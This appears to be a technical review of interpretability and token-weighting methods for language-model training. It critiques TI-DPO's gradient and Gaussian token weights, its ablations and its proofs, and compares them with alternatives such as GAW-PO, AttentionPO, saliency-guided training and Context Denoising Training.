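Here $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, CE is the usual next-token loss, and $\tau$ is a target close to the original model's loss. During training, a multiplier increases the weight on CE whenever CE exceeds $\tau$ and reduces it otherwise. The pressure to close gates therefore grows until the model's predictions start to get worse.

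GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its edges and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, and OLMo largely kept its performance on a range of benchmarks.

#### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues then looked for the circuit, or set of internal components, that produces the model's behaviour on each of several simple tasks. They ran the model on a prompt and on a corrupted version that led to a different answer. They measured how much each component contributed to the model's preference for the correct answer by swapping in its activity from the corrupted run. They then ranked the components and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of that preference.

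To continue a repeated string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads and the sparse version needed nine. Those nine mostly showed a recognizable copying pattern, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance. Other tasks included choosing the right name in a sentence and completing the documentation of a computer function. Across the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than the original models' circuits.

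Some reduction in edges was inevitable, because the sparse models had so few left. GPT-2 kept one edge in 455 and OLMo one in 227, so even after a 97-fold reduction, the circuits took up a larger share of the model's edges than before. The reduction in heads is less automatic, and it makes the circuits easier to study.

The circuits also come from a new model, which Draye and colleagues trained to imitate the original's predictions. The original may produce those predictions in a different way.

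### Simple wiring and a list of important tokens

Many input tokens may matter for a task even if the model needs only a small circuit of internal connections to do it. OLMo-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. In a 512-token text, keeping 0.44% of the edges leaves each token with about one incoming connection per head, or more than 1,000 over the whole network. Many of these may come from the same few tokens, but the training objective doesn't require this. Even with a single connection per layer, information from several tokens could reach the output by passing from one position to the next.

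In an example from Draye and colleagues, the sparse GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Five late connections carry most of the effect of the features related to "large" to the final position, and all five start at the token "large". In the original model, the same analysis involved more than forty heads. A list of important tokens based on these five connections would include "large" but leave out "opposite", which the correct answer also depends on.

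But features related to "opposite" also influenced the vectors that determined whether these five connections were active, so the word affected the prediction even though none of the connections started there. The attention pattern correctly shows where the information travelled in the last stage, but a list of important tokens based on it would omit "opposite", which is essential to the sentence.

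Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, that attribution methods indicate which parts of the input matter to a prediction, but not necessarily how the model uses them. Even a perfect attribution method might give high scores to both "opposite" and "large" without revealing whether the model looked up a stored pair of opposites or combined the two words in some other way. The sparse circuits help show how the model uses the tokens. Testing whether sparse attention also finds the right tokens would require comparing the attended positions with tokens known to control the output, as Bastings and colleagues did with their planted words.

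## Ablations of gradient-based token weights in preference training

Some researchers use gradient scores to train language models rather than to explain them, giving more weight to high-scoring words in a response when the model learns from human preferences. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that these scores can be noisy, and its method, TI-DPO, mixes them with a fixed bell curve that favours the middle of the response. The paper also reports ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time, which test fairly directly whether constraining the scores this way helps.

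### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y^w$ and a rejected one $y^l$. For each token it compares the probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with the probability under a frozen copy called the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

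The loss adds up these log-ratios for each response and takes the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_t r^w_t-\sum_t r^l_t\Big]\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

At the start, the two models are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the difference in brackets becomes $\log 4$. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls to 0.626. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference before the loss levels off.

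DPO gives every token a weight of 1 in the sum $\sum_t r_t$. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAW-PO* that a rejected answer may contain valid facts and correct calculations, and that DPO lowers their probability along with that of the mistake. Token-weighted methods instead use $\sum_t w_t r_t$, where $w_t$ is the weight of token $t$.

The overall size of the weights matters as well as their pattern. Multiplying every weight by 0.5 is the same as leaving the weights at 1 and halving $\beta$. A fair test of a weighting scheme must therefore keep the total weight fixed or retune $\beta$ for each version.

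### How TI-DPO calculates its weights

Yang and colleagues calculate the weights separately for each response:

1. Run the response through the model up to its last-but-one token and take the largest logit for the next token.
2. Compute the gradient of that logit with respect to each token's embedding $e_i$, and take its L1 norm, $I_i=\|\nabla_{e_i}\max(L_{T-1})\|_1$.
3. Divide each norm by the sum of all the norms, so that the scores add up to 1.
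4. Compute a Gaussian centred on the middle of the response, $P(t)=\exp\big(-\tfrac12\big(\tfrac{t-\mu}{s}\big)^2\big)$, with $\mu=(T-1)/2$ and $s=T/4$.
5. Mix the two: $w_t=\lambda\,I^{\text{norm}}_t+(1-\lambda)\,P(t)$.

Their final setting is $\lambda=0.7$. The extra backward pass roughly doubles the training time.

TI-DPO also adds a triplet loss. During training, the model generates a third response, and the loss penalizes it unless its token log-ratios are closer to those of the preferred response than to those of the rejected one.

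The output chosen in step 1 has little to do with preference. Yang and colleagues describe a critical token as one that strongly affects the reward, but they compute the gradient from the model's best guess at the last token of the response. If the response ends in a full stop, that guess is probably the full stop. The score then measures how much each earlier word affects the model's prediction of a full stop, which could be quite different from how much that word matters to a person choosing between two answers.

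The largest logit also has the weakness that Srinivas and Fleuret identified. Adding the same function to every logit changes its gradient without changing any prediction, so two models that behave identically could produce different token weights. And because the gradient's norm is never negative, it doesn't distinguish tokens that support the predicted word from tokens that count against it.

### The weights for a 100-token response

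For 100 tokens, the normalized gradient scores average 0.01. The Gaussian, as printed, is about 1 in the middle and 0.14 at either end, averages 0.60, and adds up to 59.8. Yang and colleagues call both patterns distributions, which suggests the Gaussian should also add up to 1, but their formula gives what they call the unnormalized value, and they give no later step that divides it by the total.

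Suppose the last token has 20% of the total gradient score and the other 99 tokens share the rest equally. With $\lambda=0.7$, the weights are:

| Token | Gradient score | Weight, Gaussian normalized | Weight, Gaussian as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.200 | **0.141** | 0.182 |
| Middle | 0.008 | 0.011 | **0.306** |
| First | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.048 |
| Total for all 100 tokens | 1 | 1 | 18.6 |

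With a normalized Gaussian, the last token has 13 times the weight of a middle token. With the printed formula, it has less weight than a middle token, although its gradient score is 25 times as high. It would need 37% of the total gradient score to match the middle token's weight. Gradients supply 70% of the total weight with the normalized Gaussian but under 4% with the printed formula, which therefore weights tokens almost entirely by position.

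The total weight also differs from DPO's, which is 100 for a 100-token response. If the weights add up to 1 and $\beta$ stays at 0.1, the average token counts as much as it would in DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.001. With the Gaussian as printed, the equivalent $\beta$ is about 0.019.

#### The released code

The documentation for the released code, *Token-importance Direct Preference Optimization (TIDPO)*, lists normalized gradient scores and a mixture with a Gaussian, but doesn't specify whether the Gaussian is normalized. Its default for $\lambda$ is 0.2 instead of 0.7, and its default divisor for the Gaussian's width is 8. If that divisor applies to the response length, as the 4 in $T/4$ does, the curve is half as wide as in the paper.

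| Settings | Gradients' share of total weight, Gaussian normalized | Gradients' share, Gaussian not normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Paper: $\lambda=0.7$, width $T/4$ | 70% | 3.8% |
| Code defaults: $\lambda=0.2$, width $T/8$ | 20% | 0.8% |

A comment in the settings describes a larger divisor as a weaker prior. This fits an unnormalized Gaussian, whose total shrinks as it narrows, whereas a normalized one would keep the same total and become more concentrated. The comment is weak evidence that the code leaves the Gaussian unnormalized, since it may not match what the program does.

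The documentation describes the defaults as suitable for quick checks and recommends searching over several settings, including $\lambda$ and the width, to reach the paper's results. The code also adds a term that penalizes some kinds of drift from the reference at each position. The paper's loss formula doesn't include this term, although its list of settings gives a value for it.

#### Weights shown in the paper's examples

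Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "I have a headache, what should I do?" The preferred response recommends "that you seek medical attention promptly and avoid self-medicating". They report weights of 1.00 for "promptly", 0.92 for "avoid" and 0.03 for the "and" between them.

Neither version of the formula can produce these numbers at $\lambda=0.7$. With a normalized Gaussian, all the weights would add up to 1, but the six largest in this response add up to 5.46. With the printed Gaussian, "and" would get more than 0.1 from its position alone. The reported weights may be gradient scores before mixing, rescaled so that the largest is 1. If so, they look sensible partly because they leave out the Gaussian.

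### What the ablations found

The ablations used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues scored each version in six categories. The table shows three of these categories and the average of all six.

| Version | Maths | Instruction following | Reliability | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 77.7 | 51.5 | 76.8 | 54.0 |
| Random weights | 77.8 | 55.0 | 78.0 | 55.2 |
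| Uniform weights | 78.2 | 58.0 | 80.0 | 56.6 |
| Softmax prior instead of Gaussian | 78.8 | 59.0 | 81.0 | 57.5 |
| No triplet loss | 79.0 | 60.5 | 83.0 | 58.3 |
| No Gaussian | 79.7 | 60.0 | 82.5 | 58.5 |
| Full method | **80.7** | **63.5** | **86.8** | **60.7** |

Taken at face value, both parts of the weighting help. Gradient scores without the Gaussian beat uniform weights by 2.5 points on reliability, and adding the Gaussian gains another 4.3. Random weights do worse than uniform ones, so unequal weighting alone doesn't explain the improvement.

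However, the description of the experiment doesn't specify whether a uniform weight means 1 or 1 divided by the response length. If it means 1, the uniform version also has a much larger total weight than the full method, so the comparison mixes the effect of the pattern with that of a different $\beta$. Removing an unnormalized Gaussian would also change the total weight, reducing it from 18.6 to 1 for a 100-token response.

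Another oddity in the table is that the full method's gains over the original model are whole numbers in all six categories (2.0, 3.0, 8.0, 5.0, 12.0 and 10.0 points). This would rarely happen with scores measured to one decimal place, so the scores may have been rounded or rescaled. Without error bars or results from repeated training runs, we can't tell how much a gap of two or three points means.

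#### Varying the mixture

A second experiment varied $\lambda$ from 0, which uses only the Gaussian, to 1, which uses only the gradient scores. It measured performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and IFEval, a test of instruction following.

| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 80.7 | 80.8 | **81.0** | 80.2 |
| IFEval | 80.8 | 81.9 | **82.0** | 81.9 | 81.0 |

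These effects are much smaller than those in the ablation table. Dropping the Gaussian lowers the IFEval score by 0.9 points here, compared with 3.5 points on instruction following in that table. The two experiments use different scales (the full method scores 81.9 in one and 63.5 in the other), but the Gaussian appears to matter less in this one.

The Gaussian alone scores within 0.4 points of the gradient scores alone on both tests, although it does not depend on what the words mean. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, nearly as large as the whole range in that row. Yang and colleagues describe the results as stable for $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 0.7. If the Gaussian is unnormalized, this stability is unsurprising, because gradients would supply less than 4% of the total weight of a 100-token response at any of these settings.

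#### Comparison with other training methods

The main comparison averages results over three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It includes GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt against each other, and TIS-DPO, which weights tokens by differences in probability.

| Test | DPO | TIS-DPO | GRPO | TI-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.3 | 69.3 | **70.7** | 70.0 |
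| Maths | 69.3 | 70.5 | **75.7** | 73.0 |
| Science | 24.0 | 24.5 | **28.0** | 26.0 |
| Code | 61.0 | 65.5 | 64.3 | **67.0** |
| Truthfulness | 56.7 | **62.5** | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| Instruction following | 70.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | **75.7** |
| Average | 57.7 | 61.1 | 62.1 | **62.3** |

TI-DPO beats DPO by 4.6 points, but this doesn't measure the benefit of the token weights alone, because TI-DPO also has the triplet loss. Its 0.2-point lead over GRPO depends on which of the paper's tables one uses. Averaging the separate results for the three models puts GRPO ahead, 62.1 to 61.9. The code test, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, so a single model's score on it has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

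Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does worse than GRPO on knowledge and reasoning tasks, and suggest that these tasks depend on the logic of the whole response.

They also report that TI-DPO helps most on tasks with concentrated weights, based on a correlation of 0.65 across six tasks between the typical token weight and the gain over DPO. But a high typical weight means that many tokens have high weights, not that weight is concentrated on a few. The median weight was about 0.3 on the maths and science tests, where TI-DPO gained 3.7 and 2.0 points in the main comparison, and 0.75 on truthfulness and instruction following, where it gained 5.3 and 5.7. The correlation used different gains for maths and science, 4.7 and 5.0, and rises to 0.87 with those from the main comparison. Six tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern doesn't support the idea that the method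 works by focusing on a few key tokens.

ICLR selected *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* for an oral presentation in 2026. No one appears to have published an independent replication, which would be especially useful because the formula, the code's defaults and the example weights are inconsistent.

### The reasons given for the Gaussian

Yang and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' work on sparsity penalties and Guo and colleagues' Gaussian Transformer as evidence that constraining "the attention or importance distribution" helps a model focus on key information. Both papers constrained attention weights inside the model, and neither dealt with noise in gradient scores. The Gaussian Transformer's curve also moves with the token being processed to favour nearby words, whereas TI-DPO's stays in the middle of the response.

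The TI-DPO paper cites a third paper, *Lost in the Middle* (2024), to justify giving the middle extra weight. *Lost in the Middle* found that language models often miss information in the middle of a long input. TI-DPO, however, applies its Gaussian to the response, which the model learns to write, and changes how much each token counts in the loss rather than how the model reads. The finding about long inputs is therefore no reason to think that the middle words of a short answer determine its quality.

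In the headache example, the key word, "self-medicating", comes last. If we count each word as one token, the Gaussian peaks at "that you" and gives "self-medicating" about a sixth as much weight. In maths problems, the final answer often comes last as well.

To test robustness to a different kind of noise, Yang and colleagues corrupted up to 40% of the preference labels in the training data and measured accuracy.

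| Corrupted labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69.3 | 67.5 | 64.8 | 60.1 |
| TI-DPO | **73.0** | **72.2** | **70.8** | **68.3** |

TI-DPO lost 4.7 points and DPO lost 9.2, which is a useful result if it holds up. But wrong labels, which train the model to prefer the worse response, are a different problem from noisy gradient scores, which put too much weight on the wrong words. The experiment also compares the complete method with DPO, so the triplet loss or a smaller effective $\beta$ could explain TI-DPO's smaller drop.

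Testing the Gaussian's effect on gradient noise would require perturbing the embeddings slightly, or retraining the model, and then recomputing the weights. Part of the result is predictable because the Gaussian doesn't depend on the gradients. Any change in the gradient scores changes the weights by $\lambda$ times as much, so at $\lambda=0.7$ the fluctuation is 30% smaller. A uniform pattern, or one that favoured the two ends, would reduce it by the same amount, so stability is no reason to favour tokens in the middle.

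### What the proofs establish

Yang and colleagues' Lemma 1 supposes that only a few critical tokens affect the reward and that each of the others adds independent noise with variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. If $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of noisy tokens, the noise in the weighted sum has variance

$$\sigma_\epsilon^2\sum_{t\in\mathcal{N}}w_t^2,$$

which is below DPO's $|\mathcal{N}|\,\sigma_\epsilon^2$ whenever all these weights are less than 1. This is correct, but it has nothing to do with concentration.

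Suppose 10 of 100 tokens each contribute 1 to the true difference and the other 90 each add noise with variance 1. With weights of 1, the signal is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 9.5. Halving every weight is equivalent to halving $\beta$ in DPO. It cuts the variance to a quarter, as the lemma implies, but also halves the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at about 1.05.

The lemma also applies to weights that lower the signal-to-noise ratio. If the critical tokens are the first five and last five, the printed Gaussian on its own reduces the signal to 1.7 and the noise to 6.6. The variance falls by about half, but the ratio drops from 1.05 to 0.25. Concentration helps only when the weights favor the critical tokens, which the lemma doesn't address.

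Theorem 2 states that TI-DPO has a lower expected loss than DPO. Its proof assumes that the weighted and unweighted sums have the same average, but changing the weights generally changes the average; for example, halving all the weights halves it. Even if the theorem held, it wouldn't show that TI-DPO produces a better model, because the two methods use different losses.

The supporting training curves start at a loss of 0.700 for DPO and 0.640 for TI-DPO. In the published algorithm, both start with a model identical to the reference, so the preference part of the loss must be 0.693 whatever the weights are, and the triplet loss can only add to that. The 0.640 must therefore come from later in training or from a different formula.

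Theorem 3 concludes that TI-DPO achieves a higher expected reward for the same total drift from the reference. It assumes that non-critical tokens have weights close to zero, which is most of what a sceptic would want demonstrated. The Gaussian makes this assumption false. In a 100-token response, a middle token with zero gradient still gets at least half the average weight if the Gaussian is normalized, and 1.6 times the average if it is used as printed.

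The proof also assumes that the model will leave low-weight tokens at their reference probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, instead conclude from their own derivation that the model has more freedom to change on unimportant tokens, because the weights that reduce a token's reward also reduce the penalty for drifting from the reference. Their reading seems right, since a token with zero weight drops out of the loss, and nothing then keeps its probability near the reference.

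### Other ways to weight tokens

#### Differences in probability

*TIS-DPO* starts from the idea that DPO would work best on data in which every token of a response has the same expected reward. Real data doesn't have this property, so the method reweights the tokens to imitate data that does. As Dutulescu and colleagues describe it, the weights come from the difference between the probabilities that two contrasting language models give each token. One can create the two models by prompting or by training them separately.

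If a model inclined towards good answers gives "promptly" a probability of 0.2 and one inclined towards bad answers gives it 0.05, the word probably marks a good answer. Comparing the two probabilities measures something closer to preference than TI-DPO's final logit does, but it depends on how well the two models represent good and bad answers. Yang and colleagues argue that such weights become biased when the models are inconsistent or miss subtle differences in meaning. In their comparison, though, TIS-DPO scored slightly higher than TI-DPO on truthfulness.

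#### Model confidence

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains only on tokens whose probability under the model is below the average for their response. The method builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. ConfPO divides by the number of selected tokens instead. It needs no extra computation because training already produces the probabilities.

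In one of their examples, a model has to put five numbers in descending order and name the first. The selected tokens in the rejected response include the wrong final answer, "1".

Yoon and colleagues chose this rule after examining gradients that measure how strongly each response token would change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Saliency scores use a different gradient, which measures how the output responds to each embedding. In ten sampled sentences, most tokens had small parameter gradients and a few had very large ones. Low-probability tokens tended to have the large ones.

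That correlation is largely built into the loss. Dutulescu and colleagues note that if a model assigns probability $p$ to a token, the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the logits has an L1 norm of $2(1-p)$. The norm is 0.2 when $p$ is 0.9 and 1.8 when $p$ is 0.1. So a large gradient shows that the model gave the token a low probability, which could be because the token is a mistake or because it is a rare name.

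ConfPO did better than training on all tokens across several models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of open-ended responses. This is better evidence for concentrating on fewer tokens than TI-DPO's results, because ConfPO actually discards the others and keeps the total weight the same by dividing by the number of selected tokens. But ConfPO concentrates the training signal, and its results provide no evidence about embedding gradients or a preference for middle tokens.

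#### Agreement between parameter gradients

Dutulescu and colleagues object that the norm in TI-DPO measures how much the output depends on a token, and not whether penalizing that token would harm the preferred response. GAW-PO measures the second quantity directly. For each token in a rejected response, it computes the change in parameters that would make the token more likely. It then takes the dot product of this gradient with the gradient for the preferred response, and with the average gradient for all preferred responses in the dataset, and keeps the larger result, $s_t$. A high value means that penalizing the token would also work against good responses. The weight is

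$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right).$$

$s_t$ has a sign, unlike a norm, so the method can distinguish tokens that help from tokens that conflict. Tokens in the preferred response keep a weight of 1. To save computation, Dutulescu and colleagues calculate the gradients once before training, using a small set of added parameters as a probe.

The weights aren't very concentrated. The fraction in the formula lies between −1 and 1, so every weight falls between 0.27 and 0.73, and a token unrelated to the preferred responses gets 0.5. The penalty on rejected responses is therefore roughly half as strong as in DPO. Giving every rejected token a weight of 0.5 would separate the effect of the weaker penalty from the effect of choosing the right tokens.

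On a 7-billion-parameter language model trained with about 209,000 preference pairs, GAW-PO beat DPO by an average of 0.97 points over 11 benchmarks. It beat the best competing method by 0.65 points. As $\beta$ decreased, DPO's results got sharply worse while GAW-PO's continued to improve. Because DPO is sensitive to $\beta$, it matters whether the versions in TI-DPO's ablations had the same total weight.

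#### Attention from a judging prompt

Huang and colleagues' method, AttentionPO, prompts the model itself to choose the better of the two responses. The model outputs a single token, "A" or "B", and AttentionPO uses the last layer's attention weights from that token to the words of each response. It repeats this with the responses in the opposite order and averages the two results, which takes two extra forward passes per pair.

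The weights for each response add up to 1, and the loss multiplies them by the response's length, so the average weight is 1, as in DPO. This avoids the accidental change in $\beta$ that TI-DPO's formula can cause.

In one of the two models tested, 12.55% of the raw attention went to the first token of the response and only 3.35% to the second, although responses usually opened with unimportant phrases. Huang and colleagues corrected for this by resetting the first token to the average weight. After that, the highest-weighted token in a preferred response still had about 33 times the average weight.

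Many of the highest-weighted tokens were words such as "True", "No", "Neutral" and "Yes". These words may decide whether an answer is correct, but the model may also attend to them because they resemble the verdict the prompt asks for. Bastings and Filippova's objection to attention applies here too, since by the last layer each position contains information from earlier tokens.

AttentionPO raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 27 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 14 on Arena-Hard. It beat SimPO by up to 4 points on AlpacaEval. These results show that the weights are useful for training, whether or not they identify the tokens that led to the model's verdict.

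Huang and colleagues criticize TI-DPO for relying on token positions instead of content. The criticism doesn't apply to its gradient scores, which depend on the words, but it accurately describes the mixture as printed, in which position accounts for 96% of the weight for a 100-token response.

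## Training experiments that suppress tokens with low or misleading gradients

TI-DPO uses gradient scores to weight each token of a response in training. Other methods apply the scores to the input and hide, alter or delete tokens that look unimportant or distracting. Some are meant to produce cleaner gradients, and others better answers.

### Saliency-guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, start from the idea that irrelevant features should have gradients close to zero. Their procedure trains a model to meet this condition. For each training example $X$, it finds the features with the lowest gradients and masks them to create a second input, $\tilde X$. It then minimizes

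$$\mathcal{L}(f(X),y)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Together they train the model to classify the original input correctly and to give nearly the same output without the low-gradient features. All the experiments use $\lambda=1$.

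For text, the procedure adds up the entries of each word's gradient and replaces each low-scoring word with the previous high-scoring one. Ismail and colleagues also tried deleting low-scoring words or replacing them with random words or placeholders, but these methods worked less well.

If the sum keeps the signs of the entries, it ranks words in the same order as the plain average, which did badly in Bastings and colleagues' test on BERT. In the toy review "film drags badly", the sums are 3, 4 and 0, so the procedure would replace "badly" and produce "film drags drags". Losing "badly", which contributed most of the logit, would lower it from 5 to 2.5, and training would then push the model to rely less on that word.

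#### Results on text

Ismail and colleagues trained LSTM classifiers on film reviews, on claims to check against a source text (FEVER) and on sentence pairs (e-SNLI). They masked 60% of the words in the film reviews, 80% in FEVER and 70% in e-SNLI. Accuracy on the complete texts rose slightly, from 88.9% to 89.8% on the film reviews, from 72.3% to 72.6% on FEVER and from 90.3% to 90.7% on e-SNLI. The film-review gain amounts to about two more correct classifications among the 200 test reviews.

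They then ran a deletion test on the words with the highest gradient scores. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted class's probability falls when these words are removed (higher is better), and sufficiency is how much it falls when only these words are kept (lower is better).

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Saliency-guided | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, comprehensiveness | 0.200 | **0.240** | 0.056 |
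| FEVER, comprehensiveness | 0.007 | **0.008** | 0.001 |
| e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.117 | **0.126** | 0.058 |
| Film reviews, sufficiency | 0.042 | **0.013** | 0.294 |
| FEVER, sufficiency | 0.012 | 0.011 | **0.003** |
| e-SNLI, sufficiency | 0.420 | 0.387 | **0.366** |

The film-review results are clearly better on both measures. On the other two datasets, random words did better on sufficiency than the words with the highest gradients. Random words also did better than those chosen by integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, with either kind of training. Ismail and colleagues suggest that cutting a text down to a few words may distort the test.

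The improvement in sufficiency also has a simpler explanation than more faithful gradients. Saliency-guided training teaches the model to handle texts that are missing most of their words, and the sufficiency test uses such texts. Training with random words masked might improve sufficiency too, but the text experiments don't include that comparison. They also don't measure how the scores change after small changes to the input, so they provide no direct evidence about the fluctuation that partly motivated the method.

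#### Results with known features

Ismail and colleagues also used ten artificial time-series datasets with known informative features. They measured precision, the share of highlighted features that were informative, and recall, the share of informative features that were highlighted. Saliency-guided training improved precision for all six attribution methods tested on a convolutional network, but lowered it for five of the six on a transformer. The transformer's recall fell for four methods and rose by no more than 0.002 for the other two. Nearly all the networks classified at least 99% of the test examples correctly, so the difference was not visible in their accuracy.

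#### Adding attention and robustness penalties

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to classifiers built on pretrained language models. The method ranks words by integrated gradients, masks the lowest-scoring ones, and trains the model's attention to match the integrated-gradients scores on both the original and the masked text. It also penalizes large gradients and trains the model to resist worst-case changes to its embeddings.

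On short film-review sentences, the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients rose from 0.26 to 0.43, while that of random scores rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. The ranking therefore seems to have improved, but the comparison is with an ordinary model, so it doesn't separate the effect of masking from that of the robustness penalties. Agreement between attention and integrated gradients is no longer independent evidence for either one, because the training enforces it.

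### Context Denoising Training

Masking may be more useful for long inputs, where thousands of irrelevant words can surround a few relevant sentences. *Revisiting Long-Context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (Tang, Ji et al., 2025) proposes Context Denoising Training (CDT), which changes the embeddings of low-gradient tokens instead of masking them.

They first built an artificial task with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. In one example, Mary goes to the office, gets an apple, goes to the bathroom and drops the apple there. The question asks where the apple was before the bathroom, and the answer is the office. The input contains four kinds of text:

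- supporting facts, such as Mary's movements
- interfering facts, such as Mike going to the office or Daniel picking up a football
- long irrelevant documents
- a few rare tokens, such as emojis

Tang and colleagues compared two ways of finding the relevant tokens with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first counts how often a token is among those with the highest attention weights. Irrelevant documents received about 0.72 of this score whether the model answered correctly or not. Supporting facts received 0.20 when the answer was correct and 0.13 when it was wrong, while interfering facts received 0.09 and 0.15 respectively.

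#### The "Integrated Gradient score"

The second measure, which they call the Integrated Gradient score, multiplies each attention weight by the absolute gradient of the loss with respect to that weight:

$$A\odot\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A}\right|.$$

Here $A$ contains the attention weights of one head, and the final score averages over all heads and layers. Despite its name, this is not integrated gradients. It has no baseline or path, so it doesn't correct for saturation. Li and colleagues use nearly the same quantity, without the absolute value, and call it scaled attention.

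Like the norm in TI-DPO, the absolute value doesn't distinguish helpful tokens from harmful ones. Suppose two tokens each have an attention weight of 0.2, and the loss gradients are −3 for the first and 3 for the second. Both tokens score 0.6, even though more attention to the first would make the correct answer more likely and more attention to the second would make it less likely.

Tang and colleagues count both supporting and interfering facts as critical tokens, so a method gets credit for finding a misleading fact. By this standard, their score separated critical from irrelevant text much better than attention did. But they count only unrelated text as noise, which excludes the facts most likely to cause a wrong answer.

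The comparison also gives the gradient method extra information, because its loss depends on the correct answer, while the attention weights come from the model's own attempt to answer. This is reasonable during training, when the answer is available, but it makes the result weaker evidence about explanations. When the model answers wrongly, the gradient shows which tokens affect the right answer, not which ones led to the wrong one.

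#### Choosing tokens with the mean gradient

Computing this score takes so much memory that eight 92-gigabyte graphics cards could handle only 12,000 tokens. CDT therefore uses the L2 norm of the loss gradient with respect to each token's embedding, which is ordinary gradient saliency.

Tang and colleagues derive a proportional relationship between the two scores, but the derivation is loose. An embedding affects the output through both the attention weights and the vectors that attention combines, and the derivation ignores the effect through the vectors. It also assumes, without proof, that the loss is more sensitive to larger attention weights. Their direct test on the artificial task is better evidence. The 30 tokens with the largest gradient norms included more critical tokens and fewer irrelevant ones than the 30 with the highest attention weights.

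During training, CDT treats every token with a below-average gradient norm as noise. If four tokens have norms of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the mean is 2.5 and CDT treats the first two as critical. If the largest norm rises to 10, the mean becomes 4 and the second token becomes noise, although its own gradient hasn't changed. An unstable gradient for one token can therefore change how the method treats others.

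#### Changing the irrelevant embeddings

CDT leaves the critical tokens alone and changes the embedding $e_i$ of each irrelevant token to

$$e_i' = e_i-\eta\beta\,\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is 0.00001 and $\beta$ is 5 in the main experiments, so a token whose gradient has a norm of 1 moves by 0.00005. The model then trains on the altered input. The extra pass through the model adds about half an hour per 50 training steps on eight A100 graphics cards.

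Subtracting the gradient from a token's embedding is a step of gradient descent, so it moves the embedding in the direction that makes the correct output more likely. It doesn't erase the token or make it more neutral. In effect, it adds a small amount of information about the answer to the irrelevant tokens.

In a preliminary test, subtracting gradients in this way raised attention to critical tokens nearly tenfold and slightly reduced attention to irrelevant ones. This shows that the change affects attention, but not that the altered tokens had been a source of noise. Moving randomly chosen tokens, or the critical tokens, along their own gradients would also lower the loss and might shift attention similarly. Tang and colleagues' ablations vary the detection method and the step size, but don't include this comparison.

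#### Results on long texts

LongBench-E is a set of 12 tasks with long inputs, in five categories. The table gives average scores. LongCE, a competing method, gives more weight in the loss to tokens whose prediction depends on distant text.

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary training | LongCE | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 25.50 | 25.52 | 34.62 | **39.31** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.13 | 37.55 | 36.90 | **38.89** |
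| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.61 | 48.72 | – | **50.92** |

The paper lists 34.62 as the average for ordinary training of Llama-3-8B, but the five scores in that row (25.29, 21.49, 20.36, 32.69 and 27.76) average 25.52. The listed number is probably a copying error, since it matches the LongCE average in the next row. Correcting it increases CDT's lead over ordinary training from 4.7 to 13.8 points.

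The five scores also look doubtful. Each is within 0.2 points of the score before training, even though the same training raised the model's average on BABILong, a test of reasoning over long texts, from 13.0 to 29.6. The comparison with LongCE is more reliable for this model. Although the average rose, CDT lowered the model's score on questions about single documents from 25.2 to 17.0.

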